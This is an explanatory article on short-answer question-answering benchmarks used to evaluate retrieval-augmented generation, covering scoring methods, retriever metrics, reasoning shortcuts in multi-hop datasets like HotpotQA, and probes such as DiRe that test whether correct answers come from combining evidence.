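# Short-answer benchmarks and the evaluation of retrieval systems

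## What is a short-answer benchmark, and how is a retrieval system scored on it?

A short-answer benchmark is a set of questions, each with a stored answer of a few words, that researchers use to score question-answering systems automatically. The stored answer is usually an entity, which here means a date, a number, or a named thing such as a person, place, work or organisation. These benchmarks are the standard test for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from passages that a search component fetches. The score depends only on how well the system's words match the stored answer, so a system can sometimes score well by finding one passage that names the right entity, without combining the facts that the question's writer intended it to use.

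### From documents to an answer

The design takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The opening example in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) can illustrate how such a system works. It concerns Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock band, one of whose members died just before the release of its album "Apple". The question is which band that member had been in before, and the stored answer is "Malfunkshun". The evidence is in two Wikipedia paragraphs. A reader learns from the one on Mother Love Bone that the frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the album was due, and from the one on "Return to Olympus", Malfunkshun's only album, that Wood had been Malfunkshun's lead singer.

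Before anyone asks a question, the system's builder cuts the documents into passages, short pieces that the system retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Kamalloo, Clarke and Rafiei (2023), in *Limitations of Open-Domain Question Answering Benchmarks for Document-level Reasoning*, attribute this practice to neural models' difficulty with long inputs. It works only if the collection repeats its facts often enough for the answer to appear within a single passage. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* that many builders now use longer passages, for example of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words).

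The retriever then ranks the passages by their expected relevance to the question. An older method, BM25, scores a passage by the keywords it shares with the question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained a neural alternative, which Lewis and colleagues built on. One network turns every passage into a list of 768 numbers in advance. A second does the same for the question when it arrives, and the retriever returns the passages whose lists have the largest dot products with the question's list. Training raises the dot product for passages that belong with a question and lowers it for the rest, so a match doesn't depend on shared words. For example, a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings can retrieve a passage about the villain Sauron.

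Only the top k passages go to the language model, where k is a number the builder picks, commonly between 5 and 100. For the Malfunkshun question, the paragraph on Mother Love Bone should rank high, since the question contains the names of both the band and the album. The paragraph on "Return to Olympus" mentions Mother Love Bone once, in brackets, and may rank too low to be included.

Last, the language model writes the answer. In one version of the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the model reads the question with one passage at a time and assigns each candidate answer a probability. The system then adds these up, weighting each by the retriever's confidence in the passage:

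p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Although the model never reads two passages together, this version gave a stored answer for 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, one of the benchmarks described below, compared with 41.5% for the earlier system by Karpukhin and colleagues. Most current systems put all the fetched passages into one prompt. In *Finding the Right Balance*, for instance, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) gave their model five passages and the instruction "Give only a short, direct answer."

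The model can also answer some questions from what it learned in training. Researchers call a system closed-book when it relies on that knowledge alone, and a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters got 34.5% on the same test. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no fetched passage contained the answer. The final score therefore reflects both retrieval and the model's prior knowledge.

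### Four question sets

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) set the pattern for short-answer benchmarks. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid them to write questions whose answers they could highlight in the text. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Because the workers had the paragraph in front of them, their questions often reuse its wording. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that this overlap is one reason SQuAD was the only one of five datasets on which BM25 beat the neural retriever they trained.

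Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from real queries of eight words or more that people typed into Google. They gave annotators each query with a Wikipedia page from the search results. The annotator marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and within it a short answer if there was one. For a query about the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair, the short answer is "jet-black". For 13% of the queries, annotators found only a long answer. One of these asks why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R". A test that accepts only short answers leaves out questions like that. Retrieval researchers generally use an open version of the dataset, with 3,610 test questions, in which the system has to find the text itself.

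To build TriviaQA, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 96,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts from 14 quiz websites, and only afterwards gathered documents containing the answers from the Web and Wikipedia. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is "The Guns of Navarone".

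HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions written to be multi-hop, meaning that they need facts from two or more passages, with one fact leading to the next. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked for questions that need both. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, which the dataset stores as supporting facts. The answers are similar to TriviaQA's. In a sample of 100, 68 were names of some kind and 17 were dates or numbers.

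### Bridge and comparison questions, and two settings

About three quarters of the HotpotQA questions are bridge questions. To get a worker to write one, Yang and colleagues followed a hyperlink from the first paragraph of one article to another article and showed the worker the first paragraphs of both. Their example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to identify him as Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, before looking up his birthday. In the Malfunkshun question, the bridge entity is Andrew Wood.

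A comparison question asks about two entities of the same kind, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Some have yes-or-no answers because this form can require the reader to use the articles on both entities. A reader with only the Iron Maiden article can answer which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC comes from the UK, but needs both articles to answer whether the two bands come from the same country.

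The benchmark has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives the two paragraphs that the worker saw, mixed in random order with eight distractors that a keyword search returned for the question, so it has almost no searching left to do. In the open-domain setting, which Yang and colleagues call "full wiki", the system must find the paragraphs itself. The collection it searches holds only the first paragraph of each Wikipedia article, more than five million in all, though the setting is often described as covering all of Wikipedia, as in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019).

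Scores fall much more on bridge questions than on comparison questions in the open-domain setting. On the development set, the baseline model that Yang and colleagues tested matched the stored answer exactly on 43.4% of bridge questions with ten paragraphs and 19.8% in the open-domain setting. For comparison questions, the score fell from 48.6% to 43.9%. A comparison question usually names both entities, so a keyword search can find both paragraphs, whereas a bridge question leaves out the entity that the reader is supposed to discover.

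### Scoring the answer

Exact match and token F1, the two scores that Rajpurkar and colleagues used for SQuAD, became the standard ones. Exact match is 1 if the system's answer equals a stored answer once the scorer has removed punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. The scorer treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and counts the words they share. Precision, P, is the share of the system's words that also occur in the stored answer. Recall, R, is the share of the stored words that also occur in the system's answer. Then

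F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several stored answers, the scorer keeps the best result, and then averages over all questions.

Suppose the stored answer is "Barack Obama" and the system replies "President Barack Obama". Two of the reply's three words match, so precision is 2/3. Both stored words appear in the reply, so recall is 1. F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. If the system instead writes a correct sentence of 30 words, not counting articles, that contains "Barack Obama", recall is still 1, but precision drops to 2/30 and F1 to 0.125. The wrong answer "Michelle Obama" would get an F1 of 0.5. An instruction to answer briefly, like the one Brouillette and colleagues gave their model, mostly serves to avoid this penalty.

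Benchmark makers reduce the problem by storing more than one answer to each question. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two extra answers for each question in SQuAD's development and test sets, and Joshi and colleagues accept any alternative name that Wikipedia lists for the entity. Even so, people's answers don't always match. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against the others', exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%, mostly because one person included words that another left out, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" instead of "monsoon trough".

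HotpotQA also has a joint score for the answer and its evidence. The system names the sentences it relied on, and the scorer compares them with the dataset's supporting facts. Joint F1 is calculated from the product of the answer and evidence precisions and the product of the answer and evidence recalls. A correct answer with the wrong sentences gets a low joint score. In the distractor setting, the baseline had an answer F1 of 59.0 and a joint F1 of 41.4.

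### Scoring the retriever

Researchers also score the retriever separately, before a language model reads the passages. Recall at k is the share of the needed passages that appear among the top k retrieved. If a question needs two passages and the top five include one of them, recall at 5 is 0.5. Someone must first mark which passages are needed, as crowd workers did for HotpotQA.

Nobody marked the relevant passages for TriviaQA, which began as only questions and answers. The common substitute is to count a passage as relevant if it contains the answer string, a rule stated in *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021). Top-k accuracy is then the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains a stored answer. On Natural Questions, the neural retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues reached a top-20 accuracy of 78.4%, compared with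 59.1% for BM25. Many papers also call this figure recall at k, although one passage containing an answer earns full credit however many facts the question needs. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) also reports precision at k, the proportion of the top k passages that are relevant, but it still counts a passage as relevant if it contains the answer.

The string rule is also used to train retrievers. For TriviaQA, Karpukhin and colleagues trained the retriever to prefer the highest-ranked BM25 passage containing the answer over high-ranking passages without it. Their results gave some support for relying on the rule. Training on passages that annotators had marked worked only slightly better than training on passages that merely contained the answer, and retrievers that scored higher under the rule led to more correct final answers.

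A text can contain the answer string without answering the question. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a text that describes "The Guns of Navarone" as a 1961 war film by J. Lee Thompson but never mentions the Dodecanese Campaign. They had a person check documents containing the answer, and 79.7% of those from Wikipedia and 75.4% of those from the Web also had the facts needed to reach it. These documents averaged nearly 2,900 words. A 100-word passage has less room for the other facts, so the rate for passages could well be lower. Counting every passage that contains the string as relevant can also make a simple question seem to need several pieces of evidence. Brouillette and colleagues found about 4.6 relevant passages per query in the Natural Questions data they used, although each question needs only one fact, so they had to collapse the passages into one for part of their study.

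### Why the format spread

A script can check thousands of short answers with little effort, and every laboratory that runs the same script on the same answers gets the same score. Rajpurkar and colleagues listed ease of evaluation among the benefits of restricting SQuAD answers to pieces of the passage. MS MARCO, a set of Bing search queries with free-form answers, instead relied on measures of word overlap with a reference text. Yang and colleagues pointed out that such measures agree poorly with human judgement, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues had similar doubts.

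Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025) report in *GRADE* that the great majority of RAG studies still test on questions that need one passage, typically from Natural Questions or TriviaQA, and score the answers by exact match or token F1. In an October 2026 paper, Brouillette and colleagues still use HotpotQA and Natural Questions and report recall at k, exact match and token F1.

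## How can finding one entity replace the reasoning a question was meant to test?

Whether a question needs two facts depends on its wording, the paragraphs supplied with it, and how many clues the writer included. A question meant to require combining two facts can therefore have a shortcut, a way to reach the stored answer without the intended reasoning. Usually the system finds one entity that fits part of the question and stops there.

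### Four kinds of shortcut

Sometimes the evidence contains only one candidate of the right type. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a HotpotQA question about the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the reserve protects. The paragraph on the reserve names the bonobo, and the paragraph on the bonobo gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". The eight distractor paragraphs came from a keyword search on the question, so they share its wording but mostly describe nature reserves and islands with French names. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and copy the former name without learning what the reserve protects.

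Finding one entity can also replace reasoning within a single passage. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a text about the Scholastic, a college magazine begun as a one-page journal in September 1876. The question asks when the Scholastic journal came out. A careful reader would recognize that the journal and the magazine are the same thing and that "begun" means "came out". But the passage contains only one date, so a system can answer correctly just by looking for a date.

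A question can also have more clues than it needs. One HotpotQA question asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had a single founder, so a system can answer from the text that names him, regardless of the distractors around it.

In other cases one sentence gives the answer. One HotpotQA question, about when the band Poison released the album "Shut Up, Make Love", has no second step. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) gives a less obvious example, a question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. However, the sentence that places the Oberoi Group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a system can pick it by word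 overlap, without reading about the family.

A question can even name the document to look in. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, examined benchmarks for RAG over PDFs, scans and slides before building their own, Double-Bench. They found that two benchmarks made for RAG, ViDoSeek and MRAMG-Bench, tend to put the source document's exact name or page into the question. One example asks what CIVA UT includes "according to page 9" of a named document. Someone who already knows the page hardly needs a search system, and a retriever can find the document by matching its title instead of its content.

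Shen and colleagues also object to multi-hop questions that merely join two separate ones, such as a question about a player's passer ratings and number of touchdowns. A system can look up the two figures in either order, since neither helps to find the other.

### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

To measure how much of HotpotQA has shortcuts, Min and colleagues built a model that cannot combine paragraphs. It uses BERT, a language model from 2018, and reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph i it proposes an answer and also produces a score, y_empty(i), which is high when the paragraph seems to contain no answer. The system returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score:

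chosen paragraph = argmin over i of y_empty(i)

In training, the target for this score was 0 for the paragraph containing the answer and 1 for the others. The model processes each paragraph separately, so it can't use the Lomako paragraph to narrow its search to bonobos.

In the distractor setting, where each question comes with ten paragraphs, Min and colleagues' model scored 67.08 F1. The best systems on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76 and 69.63, and the baseline that Yang and colleagues published with the dataset scored 58.99. The comparison is slightly loose because Min and colleagues used the validation set, while the leaderboard used a hidden test set. Still, the systems designed for multi-hop reasoning scored less than three points higher than a model that couldn't do it.

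The model also needed little of the question. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, F1 fell only to 52.13. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which is still enough to find the answer in those ten paragraphs.

A score of 67 doesn't mean that two thirds of the questions need only one paragraph, because F1 gives partial credit for partly correct answers and the model can guess between two or three candidates of the right type. Min and colleagues mention this guessing but did not measure it.

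Min and colleagues ran a similar test on people. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. The other group saw nine, without the supporting paragraph that did not contain the answer, and scored 82.06.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs to answer them:

- 27 needed more than one hop. One asks in which city a university stands where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor, and the distractors include other universities.
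- 35 had weak distractors, like the bonobo question. Another asks which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell" held, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any.
- 26 had redundant evidence, like the Kaiser Ventures question.
- 8 were simple one-step questions, like the one about Poison's album.

The remaining four had wrong or ambiguous stored answers. With a sample of 100, the figure of 27 could be off by about nine points in either direction. It is also hard to reconcile with the human test, in which students lost only five points without the second paragraph. The difference may be because the students guessed among a few candidates or used what they already knew.

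Comparison questions were harder to solve from one paragraph. Min and colleagues used rules about wording to estimate that 45% always need both paragraphs, such as who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively. Another 36% may need both. For example, a reader asked whether Hot Rod and The Memory of Our People are both magazines can answer "no" after learning that Hot Rod is not one, but must check the second if Hot Rod is a magazine. Another 17% need only one paragraph, such as which of two writers came from England. The model scored 54.46, 56.16 and 70.54 on the three groups. Most of these questions offer two options, so the first two scores are close to chance, and lucky guesses make up part of the model's overall result.

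Chen and Durrett independently reached a similar conclusion with a model that scores each sentence separately and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. The better of their two versions picked correctly on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. The same model scored 88.0% on SQuAD, whose questions rarely need several sentences. Like Min and colleagues, they warn that such a test can overestimate how many questions a model could answer this way, since the right sentence may contain several plausible answers.

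A multiple-choice version of HotpotQA added nine entities, picked at random from the paragraphs, to each correct answer. A model given only the question and the ten options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, while the two models also given the paragraphs scored 70.0% and 68.8%. Random options are often of the wrong type, so a model can often find the answer by picking the entity whose type fits the question.

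### Do systems take the shortcuts?

These results show that shortcuts exist, but not that a given system uses them. A system that reads both paragraphs together could follow the intended steps and get the same score as one that matches types. Telling them apart requires a different kind of test, such as the probe for disconnected reasoning described in the next section.

Lai and colleagues offer some evidence that training on shortcut questions makes models depend on them. They built pairs of easy and hard questions from SQuAD. In the hard version, the passage named several entities of the right type, so the model had to recognise a paraphrase to choose between them. In the easy version, they deleted the sentences with the competing entities. BiDAF, an older reading model, scored 69% F1 on hard test questions when trained only on hard questions, and 55% when 90% of its training questions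 were easy. Models also learned the easy questions earlier in training. This controlled experiment tested only paraphrase, not multi-hop questions.

Many current systems give retrieved text to a general-purpose language model, which may never have trained on the benchmark's questions. Shen and colleagues found that such models answer multi-hop questions by gathering the most distinctive clues from all the steps and eliminating candidates that don't fit. The models seldom work through the questions step by step.

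Shen and colleagues give an example that asks for the disease an organisation works to prevent. The clues are that the organisation launched its first nationwide public service campaign in 1980 and that the disease blinds children who lack vitamin A. The model answered "xerophthalmia" but added that it had not identified the organisation, so the last clue was enough. Shen and colleagues conclude that adding hops may not make a question harder. This is a single case, though, and the model could well have known the disease from its training. The example still raises doubts about Double-Bench's method of nesting one question inside another, which was meant to force the model through each step.

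### Stronger distractors

An obvious response to the 35 questions with weak distractors is to choose better ones, and Min and colleagues tried this. For each question, they took the 50 introductory Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched its keywords and used the one-paragraph model to select the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these adversarial distractors were among the original ones. In a stricter version, they first removed paragraphs about a different type of entity than the supporting paragraphs, so that a question about a person came with distractors about other people. They then tested the model again, before and after retraining it on adversarial distractors, and the table gives its F1 scores.

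| Distractors in the test | Trained on original distractors | Trained on adversarial distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, filtered by type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors cut the original model's score by 20 points, and by 26 with the type filter. Retraining recovered most of the loss, although the model still read one paragraph at a time. Min and colleagues concluded that these distractors were not enough to force multi-hop reasoning. The retrained model may have learned to use finer clues in the question, or something about how the distractors were chosen. Its lower score on the original distractors fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

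Some later datasets were designed from the start to be hard for one-paragraph models. The best known is MuSiQue, which a later section covers. Another is 2WikiMultiHopQA. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a one-paragraph BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on it than on HotpotQA. This is weak evidence that more of its questions need several hops, because a multi-hop model also did worse at finding answers on the new dataset.

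### When the system has to search

The finding that HotpotQA is full of shortcuts holds less well in the open-domain setting, where the system must find its own paragraphs and the one-paragraph model scored only 38.40 F1. Wikipedia describes many animals with former names and many actresses who held government positions, so matching the type of entity asked for no longer singles out one paragraph. Min and colleagues conclude that whether a question needs several hops depends on both the question and its evidence. By their count, 34 of the 100 bridge questions need one hop whatever the evidence, and the 35 with weak distractors may need two once the system searches all of Wikipedia.

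The low score also came partly from the search missing paragraphs the model needed. Min and colleagues' keyword search missed the bonobo paragraph, for example, because the question never mentions bonobos. Giving the model 500 retrieved paragraphs instead of 10 raised its score only to 39.12, but adding the two supporting paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53.12. So about half of the 28-point drop from the distractor setting came from missed paragraphs, and the other half from stronger competition among paragraphs. When the supporting paragraphs were included, a model that can't combine paragraphs still got more than half of the available credit, even with 500 distractors.

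Multi-hop systems didn't clearly do better in the open-domain setting either. Of those that Min and colleagues list, four scored between 36.48 and 40.65, close to the one-paragraph model, and only one scored much higher, at 48.87.

Many recent tests fall between the two settings. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) describes a common design. The experimenters sampled 500 questions from HotpotQA and pooled the paragraphs that came with them into one collection to search. The collection has at most 5,000 paragraphs, compared with more than five million in the open-domain setting. Retrieval is still not trivial, but each answer has far fewer competitors than it would in Wikipedia, so some of the shortcuts from weak distractors probably remain.

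*GRASP* (2026) describes HotpotQA as nearly solved, both because of these shortcuts and because language models have memorised many of the answers. The next section covers memorisation.

### Questions that need a whole document

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are not presented as tests of multi-hop reasoning, but a reader might still need to understand a whole article to answer some of their questions. Kamalloo and colleagues tried to find out how many. One of their examples is the question of which year the word "panache" entered English. The Wikipedia article on the play "Cyrano de Bergerac" gives the play's date as 1897 in its opening sentence and mentions several paragraphs later that the play introduced the word. A 100-word passage is unlikely to contain both facts.

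The researchers started with 16,955 questions from three benchmarks: 3,610 from Natural Questions, 11,313 from TriviaQA and 2,032 from WebQuestions, whose questions came from Google's search suggestions. They ran three searches for each question: whole articles with the keyword method BM25, passages with BM25, and passages with a neural retriever called ANCE. They then counted how many tokens someone would have to read, from the top of each list, before reaching a text that contained an answer the benchmark accepts. They kept a question only if the article search reached an answer in fewer tokens than both passage searches. That left 325 questions, about 2% of the total.

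One of the researchers then read the results for each of these, at about five minutes per question, and found that most had other faults. In 42.5% of cases the stored answer was wrong or incomplete. For example, the stored answer to how many times the football club PSG had won the Champions League was 46, when the true answer was 0. Another 32.3% were ambiguous or impossible to answer from Wikipedia. Only 25.2%, or 82 questions, needed an understanding of the whole document, which is about 0.5% of the questions they started with.

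The true number is probably higher, because nobody read the other 16,630 questions for this purpose. The filter dropped a question whenever a passage containing the answer string turned up early, even if the passage didn't support the answer. For the panache question, any passage that mentions 1897 would count. Long articles also use up many tokens, so they could lose to a passage that matched by accident. And if the keyword search ranked the right article low, the question never reached the human check. Kamalloo and colleagues could have estimated the shortfall by reading a random sample of the discarded questions. The correction would probably not be very large for Natural Questions, since its annotators usually marked the answer inside one paragraph.

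Existing systems did poorly on the 82 questions. A BM25 passage search, followed by a language model that reads up to 100 passages, answered 41.4% of Natural Questions but 11.9% of this subset. Searching whole articles instead gave 33.5% on the full set and 14.9% on the subset. This pattern is partly due to selection, because Kamalloo and colleagues picked questions on which the passage searches did badly. The gap between 11.9% and 14.9% is also only two or three questions, and the two best systems on the subset, at 17.9% each, both searched passages. Firmer evidence that these questions need more context is that longer passages made BM25 less likely to find an answer in the full set but more likely to find one in the subset.

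### Finding the right entity can be hard

If most questions need a single passage, a benchmark can still be a demanding test of search. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a set of plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", made by fitting facts from the database Wikidata into 24 templates. No question needs more than one fact. The study compared BM25 with DPR, the neural retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, by top-20 accuracy. When trained on Natural Questions, DPR beat BM25 on that benchmark by 80.1% to 64.4%. On EntityQuestions it lost by 49.7% to 72.0%. The gap was widest for questions about people:

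| Question | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3 | 90.6 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 75.3 |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 85.0 |

DPR did well on entities that many Wikipedia pages link to and much worse on rare ones. BM25 depended less on how well known the entity was, since a rare name is a good keyword. The templates also help BM25 because they insert the entity's name, whereas people often describe an entity without naming it.

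Training DPR on birthplace questions about people not in the test raised its accuracy on birthplace questions from 25.4% to 73.9%, but lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. DPR's strong results on the standard benchmark had depended partly on the kinds of questions and entities it had seen in training.

The gap has narrowed since 2021. Shavarani and Sarkar (2024), in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, retested three retrievers on 4,710 EntityQuestions. They used mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/r over all questions, where r is the position of the first passage that contains the answer. ANCE scored 0.536, BM25 0.522 and DPR 0.456. However, they kept only questions about the 500,000 most linked Wikipedia pages, which excludes the rare entities that had given DPR the most trouble. A simpler method, which took the first 1,000 words of the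 Wikipedia article on the entity named in the question, scored 0.695. For these questions, then, identifying the entity is usually enough to find text that contains the answer.

Newer retrievers often beat BM25, but not always. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares five neural models with BM25 on four Indian government regulatory documents. Three of the models beat BM25 in 72–86% of the combinations of document and preparation method, while a fourth lost to it in 72%. BM25 did better on two of the documents, and the neural models did better on the other two.

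Better language models have also brought a new shortcut into the search itself, because a retriever built on a model that has learned many facts can guess the answer and look for passages that mention it. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers, from DPR to the recent Qwen3-Embedding. They first measured how strongly each retriever's underlying model favoured the recorded answer to a question over another entity of the same type when given no passage. They then gave the retriever two sentences that differed only in which entity they named. The more strongly the model favoured an entity, the more the retriever favoured the sentence containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

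In a harder version, the sentence with the expected entity stated the wrong relation. If the question asked where someone was born, for example, one sentence might say that the person worked in the expected city, and the other that the person was born somewhere else. The correlations were weaker, from 0.13 to 0.30, but they were positive for all eight retrievers. The sentences were short and made from templates, and Avigad and colleagues used only cases in which the model already preferred the recorded answer, so their results can't show how often the bias changes what a retriever returns from a real collection.

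The bias was stronger in versions of one retriever, Spider, tuned on short-answer benchmarks. The correlation for pairs that differed only in the entity was 0.29 for the original, 0.41 for the version tuned on Natural Questions and 0.48 for the version tuned on TriviaQA. Three versions of one model are weak evidence that such training causes the bias. On a benchmark with one stored answer per question, searching for the expected answer will often raise the score. Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to do harm when several answers are valid or when the facts have changed since the model's training, because the retriever may then favour passages with the familiar or outdated answer.

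## How can a tester tell whether a right answer came from the evidence?

A correct answer gets the same score whether the system combined two passages, picked a fitting entity from one passage, or reproduced the answer from its training. Testers tell these cases apart by changing what the system can read and checking whether its answer changes. The simplest test is to remove all the evidence. Stronger tests involve removing one needed fact, asking the system whether anything is missing, or rewriting a fact so that it supports a different answer.

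### Removing all the evidence

A question-only baseline answers without any passages, so its score measures how much the question and any answer options reveal about the answer. Chen and Durrett's question-only baseline scored 68.0% on multiple-choice HotpotQA. When a language model answers closed-book, its score reflects both clues in the question and the model's memory.

Each model needs its own closed-book run, because models differ in how many questions they can answer without retrieval. *Hi-Q* (2026), which proposes a retrieval method, includes closed-book runs of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks. The model matched the stored answer exactly on 29.4% of the questions from HotpotQA, 23.1% from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13.1% from MuSiQue. GPT-5, a stronger model, reached 25.0% on MuSiQue. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via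 Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026), Qwen3-32B-Base, an open model, matched only 3.1% of 1,500 MuSiQue questions.

The result also depends heavily on the instructions. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), one model scored 0.86 on HotpotQA questions with retrieved text. Without the text, it scored 0.00 when told not to guess and 0.67 when told to answer from its own knowledge. Retrieval would appear to add 0.86 if compared with the first closed-book run, but only 0.19 if compared with the second. Closed-book scores for GPT-4o-mini also differ between papers. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026), its replies contained the stored answer for 7.8% of 1,000 MuSiQue questions. *Hi-Q* reported a higher figure, 13.1%, even though it used exact match, a stricter score, so the prompts or the question samples must have differed.

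A closed-book run also does not detect partial help from memory. A model may know one of the two facts a question requires and still fail until a search supplies the other. When GPT-5 rewrote search queries in *Hi-Q*, it often supplied bridge entities that the search had never retrieved.

Benchmark makers can use closed-book runs to remove questions that models can answer without the evidence. *RECON* (2026), which tests how AI agents reason over long case files, first gave all 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the files. It flagged a question as guessable if at least two of the three models got it right, and its evaluation set has 1,414 questions. The filtering itself lowers these models' closed-book scores on that set, so those scores are not an independent baseline. A model released later may also know more than the three used for filtering.

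### Removing one supporting fact

In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (2020), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues designed a probe that removes only part of the evidence. It tests for disconnected reasoning ("DiRe"), in which a system treats the supporting facts separately, without using one to select or interpret another. Min and colleagues had shown that a model unable to combine paragraphs could score well. The probe estimates how much of any given model's score can be reached through disconnected reasoning.

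Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other says that India became independent in that year. No other fact in the text mentions a country gaining independence, so a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began. The probe has four steps:

1. Split the supporting facts into two non-empty parts. With two facts, there is only one way to do this.
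2. Run the model twice, each time on the full text minus one of the parts. The distractors stay in both times.
3. Combine the two outputs by a rule that involves no reasoning. For the answer, keep the one in which the model had more confidence. For the supporting facts, pool the two lists.
4. Compare the combined output with the correct one. If they match, the model meets the DiRe condition on that question.

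Without the Cold War fact, the model still has the fact that India became independent in 1947. Suppose it answers "India" with a confidence of 0.9. Without the India fact, it finds no country gaining independence and gives another answer with a confidence of 0.2. The rule keeps "India", which is correct. The model can also name the India fact in the first run and the Cold War fact in the second, which makes the pooled list correct too. It then passes both parts of the test without ever being given the two facts together.

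A question with n supporting facts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits, which makes three splits for three facts and seven for four. The probe tries them all and keeps the best result, because a model might join two of three facts and pick the third separately. If m is the scoring rule, such as exact match or token F1, then

probe(q) = max over splits {X, Y} of m(combination of the outputs without X and without Y)

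DiRe score = average over questions of min(m(output on the full text), probe(q))

Taking the minimum stops the model from earning credit in the probe for a question it got wrong on the full text. Subtracting the DiRe score from the ordinary score leaves the part of the ordinary score the model can't reach by disconnected reasoning.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a 2019 language model that reads all ten HotpotQA paragraphs together. Its answer F1 was 71.9, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting the DiRe score. The much simpler baseline from the original HotpotQA paper scored only 60.2 but had about the same number of points left. On a joint score for the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, only 3 of which came from joining facts. As a check, the researchers trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It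 scored nearly the same on the probe as on the original questions, as it should if the probe catches disconnected reasoning.

The probe shows that XLNet could get all but 17.5 of its points, or 54.4, without joining facts. It may still have joined them when it had the full text. A model might join two facts when both are present and guess the only country mentioned when one is missing. Its probe results would look the same as those of a model that never joins facts. It is safer to conclude only that about three quarters of XLNet's score is not evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

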